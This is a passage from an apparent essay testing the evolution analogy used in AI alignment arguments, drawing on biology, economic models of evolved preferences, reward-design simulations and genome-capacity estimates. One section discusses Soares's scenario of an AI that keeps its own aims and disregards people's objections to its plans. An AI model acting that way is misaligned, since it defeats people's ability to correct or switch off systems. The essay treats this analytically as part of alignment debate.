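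Biologists still disagree about which quantity organisms appear designed to maximize. Inclusive fitness leaves out certain effects of other individuals' behaviour to avoid counting the same offspring twice. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argued that this gives absurd results for an animal that can breed only with a helper, because its own offspring would count for nothing and it would always do better to help. They proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the effects of the help an animal receives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that their argument misreads the original concept, which removes only the effects of partners who depart from the population's average behaviour. They also find that where the new measure seemed to give correct predictions, two errors had cancelled out and the predictions matched those of inclusive fitness.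 The dispute may therefore make little difference to biologists' predictions, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's description of fitness in *AGI Ruin* as a very exact and simple target.

### By-products, chance and lack of foresight

Some traits were never adaptations. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin describe the tapering triangular spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Setting a dome on rounded arches always creates such spaces, but the mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought many biological traits were by-products too. The human chin, for example, may result from two parts of the jaw growing at different rates. They accused their colleagues of dividing organisms into separate traits, inventing a purpose for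 each, and inventing another whenever the first one failed.

Adaptationists reply that their method does not assume perfection. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, makes this point and adds that a biologist using the method must say which agent is supposed to be pursuing which goal. John Maynard Smith argued in 1978 that an optimality model tests particular assumptions about an animal's options and their drawbacks, not the general idea that nature optimizes. If birds lay fewer eggs than the model predicts, the biologist looks for a drawback of laying more eggs that the model left out. This is a good way to do research, although a biologist who is always willing to add another drawback will never discover that a trait has no purpose.

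By-products complicate the usual list of human departures from fitness. A love of abstract mathematics, for example, may be a side effect of abilities that were useful for other things. If so, it is more like a later use of those abilities than a failed attempt to make people want descendants.

Chance also limits what selection can do. In *genetic drift*, a variant becomes more or less common through luck in who survives and breeds. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a large population. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by 1 percent therefore disappears about 98 times out of 100, usually within a few generations, while still rare. In a small population, slightly harmful variants can also spread by luck. The absence of a useful trait is therefore poor evidence that selection did not favor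 it.

Selection also cannot prepare for the future. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. The octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind the cells. An engineer could redesign the vertebrate eye, but selection cannot take a lineage through generations of worse eyes to reach a better one. According to Birch, selection depends only on whether the current carriers of a variant do better on average than the rest. It could not have prepared people for the contraceptive pill before the pill existed. A designer who knew the pill was coming and did nothing would have been careless, but this criticism makes no sense for selection.

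### Conflict between genes in one body

Genes within an organism can conflict, which makes it difficult to meet Okasha's condition that the organism's traits serve one goal. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, describe genes that spread at the expense of other genes in the same body. Some interfere with the formation of eggs and sperm and get into more than the usual half of them. In flowering plants, certain genes in the mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of the cell, make the plant unable to produce pollen. These genes are passed on through seeds but not pollen, so they can benefit even when the plant is worse off. Okasha says that this male sterility cannot be a goal of the plant but can be treated as a goal of the mitochondrial genes.

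Something similar may happen before birth in mammals, where a few hundred genes are more or less active depending on which parent they came from. David Haig's explanation is that selection leads a fetus's paternal genes to draw more from the mother than its maternal genes do, because her later children may have a different father. A fetus that takes more from her may leave less for these half-siblings, who can carry copies of its maternal genes but not of its paternal ones.

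Suppose that a child can give up one unit of fitness to add three to a half-sibling with the same mother. A gene from the mother has a one-half chance of being in the half-sibling, so its expected benefit from helping is 1.5 units, which is more than the one unit lost. A gene from the father gets no benefit. Averaged over the whole genome, the chance is one quarter and the expected benefit is 0.75 units, which is less than the unit lost. On balance, helping benefits the half of the child's genes that came from the mother, but not the half from the father or the genome on average, so there is no single answer to what evolution "wanted" the child to do.

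How much this matters depends on how often the interests of different genes conflict. Levin and Grafen think that they usually align and that the majority of genes tends to suppress the exceptions, an idea some biologists call the "parliament of the genes". Wilson objects that if Okasha's condition demands complete unity, it is too strict, because hardly any organism would meet it. People also have conflicting motives, yet everyone still regards them as agents. If unity comes in degrees, as Wilson suggests, most organisms have enough of it for biologists to speak sensibly of their interests, though not enough to say exactly what those interests are in every case.

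Some scientists would rather avoid the language of agents. The geneticist Brian Charlesworth complained that genes do not "want" anything, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called thinking in terms of little agents a trap that is hard to get out of. As a compromise, Ågren and Patten propose that biologists use this language to come up with hypotheses and then check them with mathematical models. Haig's theory began with the question of which genes would gain, and its predictions have largely held up. Writers who use evolution as a warning about AI rarely check their hypotheses with models.

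### Flies or small dark things

A frog will snap at a fly, but it will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the frog's visual system is for. If it is for detecting flies, the frog makes a mistake when it swallows the pellet, but if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things, the frog makes no mistake, since the pellet is one. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were edible insects, so the history of selection seems to fit both descriptions, as well as a third, that the system is for detecting food.

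Dennett, the best-known defender of design language, accepted this result. He imagined moving frogs to a zoo where keepers feed them by launching food pellets past them. After many generations, their eyes might count as pellet detectors, but he saw no need for an exact moment when their function changed. He thought that interpreting an organism's design means finding the most sensible reading, and that sometimes several readings are equally sensible, so design language does not always identify a definite purpose.

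Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini drew a much more radical conclusion in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they have. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and every ancestor whose heart did one had a heart that did the other. A breeder could select for one of them because a breeder has a mind and can intend one without the other. But natural selection, as Philosophy Now's *What Darwin Got Wrong by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini* (2010) summarizes the problem, is neither a law of nature nor the work of an intelligent agent. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini therefore held that when two traits always occur together, there is no fact about which of them selection favoured. In the London Review of Books' *It Got Eaten*, Godfrey-Smith compares Fodor's ambition to what Noam Chomsky did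 to behaviourism, which was to damage a research programme by general argument alone.

The philosopher Elliott Sober had already offered an answer in the 1980s. He described a toy made of a closed tube that holds balls of several sizes and is divided by layers whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, even though it has no mind. Size, not colour, causes a ball to fall through, so painting the balls would not change the outcome. In the same way, hearts spread because they pumped, not because they made a noise. A silent heart that pumped would have worked just as well, whereas a noisy one that didn't pump would have killed its owner.

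Ned Block and Philip Kitcher gave a similar causal reply in their review of the book. Why Evolution Is True's *Two philosophers review What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) quotes their verdict that the book is "cavalier in its treatment of a serious science". Other specialists were similarly critical. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Dupre on “What Darwin Got Wrong” Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Mohan Matthen could only point to Lewontin's review as perhaps the most sympathetic by a competent reader.

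The causal reply explains why the heart's function is pumping rather than thumping, but it only partly settles the function of the frog's snapping. Thumping is a side effect of pumping and did nothing for the animal. Snapping at small dark things, however, was how frogs caught flies, which gave them food, which helped them survive and leave offspring. Each step helped cause the next, so listing the causes does not identify one of them as *the* function. Snapping would not have spread if it had never led to food, which is a reason to look beyond small dark things, but not a reason to stop at flies or at food.

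### How the choice of goal changes the size of the failure

Any measure of misalignment depends heavily on which goal one attributes to the designed thing. For example, a frog in a changed environment might snap 100 times and catch 40 flies and 60 windblown seeds, ten of which are nourishing. This same behavior has a success rate of 100 percent if the goal is to catch small dark things, 50 percent if it is to catch food, and 40 percent if it is to catch flies.

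The same applies to human cases. Two couples might use contraception and raise two children each, one where the average is 1.5 children and the other where it is four. A third couple might use contraception and have no children.

| Supposed goal of evolution | Two children, average 1.5 | Two children, average 4 | No children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Met | Met | Met |
| Raising children | Met | Met | Missed |
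| More children than rivals | Met | Missed | Missed |
| As many children as possible | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Nobody is misaligned by the standard in the top row, and nearly everyone who has ever lived is misaligned by the one in the bottom row. The top row leaves out why sex spread as a motive, which is that it led to children. The bottom row ignores that selection depends on how variants do relative to their rivals. The two middle rows describe selection better, but the second couple is misaligned under only one of them.

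Anyone who uses evolution to measure how far trained minds stray from their targets therefore has to choose the target first and justify the choice. The choice matters much less if they need only one example of a mind that departs from what selection favoured. A couple who could have had children but chose not to, and who did nothing for their relatives' children, met none of the goals in the table except sex.

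### Soares's reply about incoherence

Soares agrees with the objection that evolution cannot want anything, so nobody can say whether it "wanted" people to have many descendants or many copies of their genome. But he thinks this makes the situation no better. In his view, people would not care even if evolution could tell them to stick to their genes, and it is too incoherent to tell them anything. He expects an AI to regard humans in the same way. The AI might notice that people would object to its plans under some interpretations of what they want, decide that humans are too confused to have clear goals, and carry on.

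This reply is partly convincing. Learning what a process favoured does not by itself give anyone a reason to favour it too. Many people have read about natural selection, and very few have decided to have more children as a result. This would be true whether evolution had one clear goal, several or none. An AI that developed its own aims might likewise keep them after learning that its developers had intended something else.

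The reply gives less support to the claim that training tends to miss its target. If evolution had no definite aim, humans are not an example of a process that aimed at one thing and produced another, and can't be used to show that such misses are common. *AGI Ruin* relies on this kind of miss. Its defenders can say that the target was exact, or they can say with Soares that it does not matter if there was none, but they can't count human evolution as a failed attempt at an exact target while granting that there was no target.

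Soares uses the analogy to warn about a different problem. He compares evolution's lack of a clear wish with the vagueness of human wishes, whereas in the usual argument, fitness corresponds to the objective that developers write down for training. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, his warning concerns outer alignment, the difficulty of stating what people want, more than inner alignment.

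Human wishes are also more coherent than evolution's in one important respect. People disagree about justice, art and how many children to have, but on almost any interpretation of what they want, they do not want an AI to kill them. They can also say so, notice when a system starts to go wrong, and change it or switch it off while they still have the power to, whereas evolution could not object to the condom. An AI that disregarded people's objections would have to do so because it did not care about them, not because the objections were unclear. Soares expects an AI not to care, but evolution's incoherence is not evidence for that.

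## Why selection builds in proxies for fitness

An animal that wanted only to leave descendants would often leave fewer of them than an animal that wanted food, sex and status. Since the 1990s, economists have built mathematical models to explain why. Economics usually takes people's preferences as given, but these economists wanted to explain where preferences come from. Their models also address why people have motives other than fitness, the question Yudkowsky raises in *Thou Art Godshatter*.

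Selection builds in proxies for fitness partly because pursuing fitness directly would take too much calculation. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, considers how a designer might build an agent for a varied world. No list of instructions could cover every situation. The designer could instead give the agent the ultimate goal, but an animal built this way would have to work out how each possible action affects its reproductive success, which Page thinks is probably beyond any nervous system.

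Unlimited calculating power would not solve the problem, because an animal also lacks information. The economists treat this as a problem of delegation, in which selection is like a firm's owner designing a contract and the animal is like a manager who knows more about daily operations. In these models, "nature knows" a fact if it stayed true for enough generations for selection to adjust animals' wants to it. The "agent knows" a fact if the animal can observe or learn it during its life.

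### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studies an animal in a "bandit problem", named after slot machines, where a player has to find out by trial which of several machines pays best. An animal choosing between two places to look for food faces a similar problem. The best preferences value each outcome, such as a meal of a certain size, by the average number of offspring it produces. The animal does not know these numbers, but selection can build them into its preferences, and the animal can learn how often each place provides a meal. An animal born with these preferences can adapt quickly to unfamiliar surroundings by a simple rule of thumb, without forming beliefs about probabilities. Robson also finds that any rule that does as well as possible in all surroundings must work as if it contained exactly this scale of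 values.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a similar model of a mixed diet. Offspring arrive at the rate

λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …)

where πᵢ is the share of its time that the animal spends looking for food i, and pᵢ is its chance of finding that food in the place it has chosen. The function λ describes how diet affects reproduction. It stays the same for many generations, so selection can build it in as a set of appetites. The chances differ from place to place and change quickly, so the animal has to learn them.

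An animal might instead want only offspring and find out by experience which foods produce them. Robson and Robalino's objection is that no animal has enough offspring to learn from. In their example, option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B has these odds reversed. The animal tries each once, commits to the one that gave more, and tosses a coin if they tie. It picks A with probability

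(2/3)(2/3) + ½ × 2(1/3)(2/3) = 2/3

so it makes the worse choice one time in three. An animal born with a taste for A never does. Its expected number of offspring is 5/3, against 14/9 for the animal that experiments. This is an advantage of about 7 percent per generation, enough for the first type to double its numbers relative to the other in about ten generations.

Many animals could not run even this small experiment. Plenty of insects die before their eggs hatch, and some of the harm from mating with a sibling appears only in later generations. The first clear evidence of some dangers is fatal. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, use this last problem to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose that each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. A poisonous mushroom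 kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater very ill. Eating the mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but anyone who survives it learns to stop. A person who keeps crossing the swamp gets no such warning and has a 63 percent chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. A fear of snakes that persists even when someone says the swamp is safe can therefore be useful.

### Tastes that correct misjudgement

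In Robson's model, the animal values food because it cannot observe how food affects its reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels consider an animal that wants reproductive success and has some idea of how its actions affect that success. They find that the animal should usually want other things as well.

Their animal can accept or reject an option, such as eating. If it eats, it succeeds (survives long enough to reproduce) with probability p, and if it does not, with probability q. It cannot see either probability, only a noisy signal of each, and it turns all signals into estimates by the same rule. Let Δ be the true difference p − q and δ the animal's estimate of it. Success is worth 1 to the animal, and eating is worth an extra amount y for its own sake, so it eats when y + δ > 0. Nature knows how the probabilities and signals have been distributed over many generations, and the animal knows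 the signals on this occasion. The value of y that gives the highest chance of success satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0

This means the animal should be undecided when eating and not eating are, on average, equally good. If it already judges such cases correctly, the best y is zero and the animal should want only success. Otherwise, a taste for eating itself almost always helps.

In one of their examples, the animal sees p perfectly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of q is random and uninformative. The best taste for eating is then 1/3. It raises the animal's chance of success from 50 percent to about 52.5 percent, nearly half of the way to the 55.6 percent that a perfectly informed animal would achieve.

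Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust an animal's tastes much more easily than it can improve its beliefs. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection favours those whose diet works best, however complicated the reason. A brain born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on the body would need a huge number of lucky mutations. Similarly, mutations can easily strengthen a sex drive, but they could hardly produce someone who knows from birth that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 percent of the time.

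### A worked example

The size of the best taste is easy to calculate when everything follows a normal distribution. Suppose that eating a certain food changes an animal's fitness by an amount Δ, which varies between occasions around an average m with variance σ². The animal sees a signal s, equal to Δ plus an error that has average zero and variance τ². The best estimate of the true effect is then

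E(Δ | s) = (σ²s + τ²m) / (σ² + τ²)

which is a weighted average of the signal and the long-run average m. The noisier the signal, the more weight m receives. The animal should eat when this estimate is above zero, which is the same as eating when

s + km > 0, where k = τ²/σ²

An animal that relied only on its signal would eat when s > 0. Adding a fixed liking for the food, equal to km, turns this into the best rule. This liking is the built-in taste, which corresponds to y in Samuelson and Swinkels' model.

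Let m be 1, the variance of the effect 4 and the variance of the error 12. Then k and the best taste are both 3. An animal without the taste eats 60 percent of the time and gains 0.99 units of fitness per occasion, slightly less than the 1.00 it would gain by eating every time. With the taste, it eats 84 percent of the time and gains 1.08. An animal that saw the effect perfectly would gain 1.40.

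The animal without the taste gets signals that are right on average, but it goes wrong because good meals are more common than bad ones. A doubtful-looking meal is therefore often a good one that it has misperceived. When the signal is exactly zero, the meal is good about two times in three.

If the error shrinks to zero, k does too, so an animal with perfect understanding needs no taste. If instead the true effect hardly varies, k becomes very large and the taste outweighs almost any signal. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. People can hold their eyes open for a few seconds before the urge to blink becomes too strong to resist, and they are unlikely ever to have good information that they should keep them open longer.

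A taste suited to one set of conditions can do harm in another. The table shows the average gain per occasion after each of two changes. In the first, the food becomes harmful on average (m = −1). In the second, the food stays the same but the animal's understanding improves (the error variance falls from 12 to 1).

| | Original conditions | Food now harmful on average | Better understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
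| No taste | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.32 |
| Original taste of 3 | 1.08 | −0.34 | 1.11 |
| Best taste for the conditions | 1.08 | 0.08 | 1.32 |

When the food becomes harmful, as in the familiar case of sugar and ice cream, the old taste does much worse than no taste at all. The last column shows a less familiar problem, in which the food is as good as ever but the animal has become a better judge of it. The best taste has fallen from 3 to 0.25, and the old taste now overrides judgements the animal should trust. If a species' understanding improved faster than selection could weaken its tastes, its wants would be too strong, even if nothing else in its world had changed.

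An animal with no taste for food could behave exactly the same way if it wanted only fitness and was born believing that the average effect was m. The two animals would differ only after the food changed. If meals began making them ill, the animal with the belief could notice and revise its estimate of m, while the animal with the taste could learn the same fact and still want to eat. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. The models help explain why so much inherited information ended up among the goals, where experience does not correct it.

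### Temptation and polar bears

Some of the resulting wants look irrational. A bowl of cashews is hard to resist on the table but easy to ignore in the pantry, and many people would rather keep it out of sight. Samuelson and Swinkels explain this by how reliable different judgements are. Migration routes change within a few years, so a hunter's judgement about whether a trip is worthwhile is fairly reliable. A judgement that food is plentiful enough to skip a meal safely is less reliable, because a famine may come even after many good years. The best preferences therefore create a stronger urge to eat when food is at hand than when it must be hunted.

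In Samuelson and Swinkels's numerical example, the best extra push towards accepting the option is 1/8 for a hunt and 3/8 for a steak within reach. If the animal has the same liking for steak in both cases, set at 1/8, selection can supply the remaining 1/4 by making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten. A person with these preferences might avoid restaurants to escape temptation and would seem to be in inner conflict. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that such conflict need not be an evolutionary mistake or a result of modern life, since it could have been useful in the conditions that produced it.

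Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion for an agent that makes no errors of reasoning. The agent chooses an action x, and fitness is highest when x matches an unknown state of the world. Nature has one estimate of that state, s, from the long history of the species, and the agent has another, t, from what it sees around it. The agent doesn't know s and cannot be told. But selection can give it the utility function

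U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

where y is its offspring and λ is the precision of nature's estimate as a share of the total precision. If s is 10, t is 4 and the estimates are equally precise, the agent will choose 7, the best choice given both. If λ is 0.9, it will choose 9.4. Except in special cases, an agent that cares only about offspring will choose wrongly, because it uses only half of the available evidence.

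Rayo and Robson illustrate the weights with a hike across Baffin Island. Rivers are the greater danger overall because a hiker must cross so many, but polar bears are more frightening. A hiker rarely has a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so nature's information is precise and the fear is strong. Whether to cross a river depends on the river, so the decision is better left to the hiker's judgement.

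### Happiness and a moving standard

Desires for food or safety have fixed objects, but in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005, an early version of a 2007 article), Rayo and Becker argue that selection would favour a kind of happiness that depends on doing better than expected.

In the model, a hunter-gatherer knows the local conditions, such as where the fruit and the dangers are, and how each course of action is likely to turn out. The model treats nature as able to predict what someone in those conditions could achieve, using simple clues such as past results. The hunter-gatherer chooses whatever promises the most happiness, but the brain can only produce happiness within a fixed range, from 0 to 1, and cannot detect very small differences in it.

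These limits make a fixed scale wasteful. Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest difference a person can feel is 0.01. If the scale covers harvests from 0 to 1,000 baskets evenly, the person can't tell apart two plans that differ by fewer than 10 baskets. If the harvest will probably be about 500 and the whole scale covers 490 to 510, one extra basket changes happiness by 0.05, which is easy to feel. Rayo and Becker compare this adjustment to a pupil widening in the dark. They find that as the smallest detectable difference shrinks towards zero, the best happiness function becomes a single step. Happiness is at its maximum if the result is at least what the best plan is expected to yield, and at its minimum otherwise. If extreme feelings strain the body, the step becomes a smooth S-shaped curve around the same point.

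As conditions change, the step has to move. When good and bad fortune persist, a person's last result is a good guide to the next, and neighbours' results show whether it was a good season for everyone. In one version of the model the reference point for season t is

ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + ȳₜ − ȳₜ₋₁

where y is the person's own result and ȳ is the average among their peers. Someone who gathered 10 baskets last season while the neighbours averaged 12 will compare this season's result with 13 if the neighbours now average 15. A harvest of 12 is then a disappointment, although it is an improvement. If the neighbours average 15 again the following season, the reference point will be 12, and their success will no longer hurt. Average happiness is the same in every period, however successful a person has been.

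Robson and Robalino derive a moving standard from a simpler model, in which an animal can tell only which of several intervals an option falls into. If two options fall into the same interval, it picks at random. With one dividing line at the median, it picks the worse of two random options 25 percent of the time. That falls to 5 percent with nine lines that create ten equally likely intervals. If life improves so much that every option lies above the highest line, the animal has to guess and is wrong half the time until the lines move up.

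Consistent with this picture, students in Michigan and Los Angeles reported similar satisfaction with their lives, although the Michigan students expected Californians to be happier. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) suggest that such overestimates may be part of the evolved design, since people who foresaw how their standards would shift might make worse choices over time. This evidence does not show that selection produced the moving standard for the reason given in the models. If it did, someone who succeeds at everything and remains dissatisfied may have a normally working reward system.

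### Rewards for simulated animals

Computer simulations can test whether a proxy does better than fitness in agents that learn. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman let simulated creatures evolve in a world with food, obstacles and carnivores. Each creature had two neural networks. An action network turned the creature's sensory input into movement, and an evaluation network used the same input to judge how well things were going. Genes set the initial weights of both networks. The action network's weights then changed through learning during the creature's life, while the evaluation network's weights stayed fixed. The world gave no rewards, so creatures learned from their evaluation networks' judgements. A creature with a bad evaluation network could learn to run towards carnivores more and more efficiently, and only selection, over many generations, removed such networks.

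Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compared rewards more systematically. Their agents lived on a six-by-six grid divided by walls, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved an agent's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger added one point to its fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The corners with food and water differed between lifetimes, so every agent had to learn where to find them by trial and error, over 75,000 steps.

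The learning method was the same for every agent, but the reward it tried to maximize was not. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many of them led to more fitness than the best reward based only on fitness, meaning one that depended only on whether the agent was hungry. The best of all included these values:

| State of the agent | Reward |
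|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The agent is nearly always hungry, and when it is, this reward is 0.04 lower if the agent is also thirsty. Every reward that did better than the fitness-based ones penalized thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some rewards penalized thirst so heavily that agents focused on avoiding it and seldom ate.

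In another experiment, agents had to open one of two boxes and eat the food inside at the next step, before it escaped. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps but the boxes contained food only during the second half, so agents could not earn any fitness in the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 possible rewards made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer might have taken for play. When food appeared, they collected it at close to their full rate from the start, while agents rewarded only for fitness still had to learn how to get food from the boxes.

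The advantage comes from the agents' limits. The learning method in these experiments is guaranteed to eventually find the best behaviour for any reward, but the agents had a limited lifetime and had to explore partly at random. A small penalty for thirst gave them useful guidance long before they could have discovered that drinking leads to eating. Other experiments found similar benefits for agents that can plan only a few steps ahead or that represent their surroundings imperfectly.

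Singh and colleagues tried every reward on their list, so their results show which rewards would be best, but not that selection would find them. The evaluations of Ackley and Littman's creatures did evolve, which shows that selection can find workable rewards. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer 2010 article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, concludes that there is no sharp line between wanting something useful, such as food, and enjoying an activity for its own sake. Real animals also seem to have both kinds of motive from birth. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before eating, and monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without reward.

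### When a proxy counts as a failure

According to these models, selection should make animals with limited information and short lives want food, sex and status, even if it works as well as it can. These proxies are therefore not a sign that anything went wrong. An animal that gains 1.08 units in the worked example falls short of the 1.40 it would gain with perfect understanding, but no change in what it wants would close the gap.

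An animal's wants have failed only if it does worse than it would with different wants and the same abilities. This happens when the food becomes harmful: the old taste loses 0.34 units, while a better one would gain 0.08. To show that human values have failed in this sense, one has to show that people's circumstances or abilities have changed and that their wants now leave them with fewer descendants than other wants would. The fact that people love ice cream isn't enough to show this. Rayo and Robson warn that the arrangement may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, and they mention contraception in particular.

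The models do not establish that any particular human want arose in this way, because they show only what would be best under their assumptions, and selection may not reach the best outcome. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, which would lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. The agents in Samuelson and Swinkels's model and in Rayo and Robson's also want reproductive success alongside everything else. These models therefore explain why reproductive success should not be an animal's only motive, but not why an animal should lack that motive altogether. Explaining its absence requires Robson's point that animals have too few offspring to learn much from them, or Yudkowsky's point that nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness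 until recently.

These results are only partly reassuring for someone worried about AI. They undermine the idea that proxies arose because selection for fitness went wrong, but they also give a reason to expect proxies from any process that shapes limited agents, even one that is working well. Whether a neural network in training has the relevant limits is a separate question.

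## Whether people carry a definite set of evolved values

In the economists' models, selection can adjust tastes directly, and separately for each food and each danger. This is plausible for sweetness but less plausible for fairness, family or reputation, which no newborn understands. The difference matters because, according to the argument from evolution, people kept their proxies when conditions changed, and nobody can check that claim without knowing which proxies people inherited.

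### What genes might fix

Genes could supply the values themselves, so that children come to love their kin or resent cheats simply by maturing. They could instead supply signals, such as pain, sweetness or pleasure at a smile, from which each person learns what to value. Or they could supply little more than a general ability to learn, and values would then come mostly from experience and culture.

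Tooby and Cosmides are the best-known defenders of the view that people inherit mental content. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they argued that the mind contains many specialized mechanisms, each with built-in assumptions about one ancestral problem, such as choosing a mate or spotting people who take benefits without giving anything in return. They expect behavior to vary and compare the mind to a jukebox that plays different songs depending on where it is, so the same mechanisms could make people generous in one region and wary in another.

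AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think that genes mainly supply fairly crude signals. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out friends in certain situations. Turner and Pope call this tendency a "shard", and in their theory human values consist of shards.

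Steven Byrnes also thinks that people learn their values from inborn signals, but he expects more of these signals, and more specific ones, than Pope does. He thinks the brain has dedicated circuits behind compassion, spite and the wish to be admired. Pope expects most such high-level motives to emerge from simple rewards and a person's surroundings.

Researchers on cultural evolution give genes a different role. Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people inherit a talent for acquiring culture, including an inclination to copy successful people and follow local norms, but get the norms themselves from their group. Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that children even learn to imitate from the people around them, and that genes provide only a friendlier temperament than other apes have, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and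 a powerful general capacity to learn.

### How much a genome can specify

One way to narrow the options is to ask how much information a genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares it with the number of connections in a brain. Human DNA has about 3 billion nucleotides, its chemical letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries at most two bits, which makes about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out the target of a single connection from among 10¹¹ neurons takes

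log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits

so a full list of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter of it described the brain.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate a similar shortfall for the cortex alone, of five to six orders of magnitude. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold 200 million bits, while a table of every possible connection between its 302 neurons needs only about 90,000.

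Human genes must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a wiring diagram. Zador still concludes that most animal behaviour is inborn. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster parents of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador also explains why selection would favour inborn behaviour. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth and a rival starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive that month.

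Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether detailed abilities can pass through such a bottleneck. They trained a neural network with about 600,000 connections to recognize handwritten digits. A second network, 322 times smaller, learned to generate those connections from labels attached to each pair of neurons, much as molecular tags guide growing nerve fibres. The large network built from this small "genome" recognized 94 percent of new digits before any training of its own, compared with 10 percent for guessing and about 98 percent after full training. When the "genome" was 1,038 times smaller than the large network, the score was 79 percent.

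The inborn ability was narrow. When the researchers gave the digit-reading network pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random connections. The compression in these experiments is also thousands of times milder than the human brain would need, and the small network learned by gradient descent rather than by selection. Still, the experiment shows that a short description can contain a specific skill, so the genome's small size does not by itself rule out inborn values.

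A rough calculation supports this. If people had a thousand separate drives and each took 10,000 bits to describe, the drives would need 10 million bits in total, less than 0.2% of the genome's capacity. The first two numbers are guesses, but the drives would still fit if either were ten times larger, so storage is not the main obstacle to inherited values.

### The problem of locating a concept

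In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, a 2022 post, Turner objects that an inborn fear of death would require the genome to locate a learned concept in the brain. People's concept of death consists of connections in the cortex that form during their lives. An inborn circuit that made people afraid whenever they thought about death would have to be attached, before birth, to the neurons that will later represent it, but nothing determines in advance which neurons those will be. Turner compares this to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees and has to write, before training starts, a program that finds the AI's future concept of a tree.

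Turner argues that learned concepts do not always end up in roughly the same place, since the brains of people born blind have a very different layout. A circuit wired to detect the concept of a person in its usual position would probably miss it in a blind person, yet blind people care about others. He concludes that genes cannot build detectors for thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner, or about someone's higher status. They can build a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places.

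Turner has been less certain of this than his title suggests. He first put the chance that evolution had found some way around the problem below 4 percent, then at 8 percent, then at 3 percent. In 2024 he raised it to 30 percent because of gradient routing, a new training method that can confine particular kinds of learning to chosen parts of a neural network. Genes might do something similar in the cortex, though he knows of no evidence that they do.

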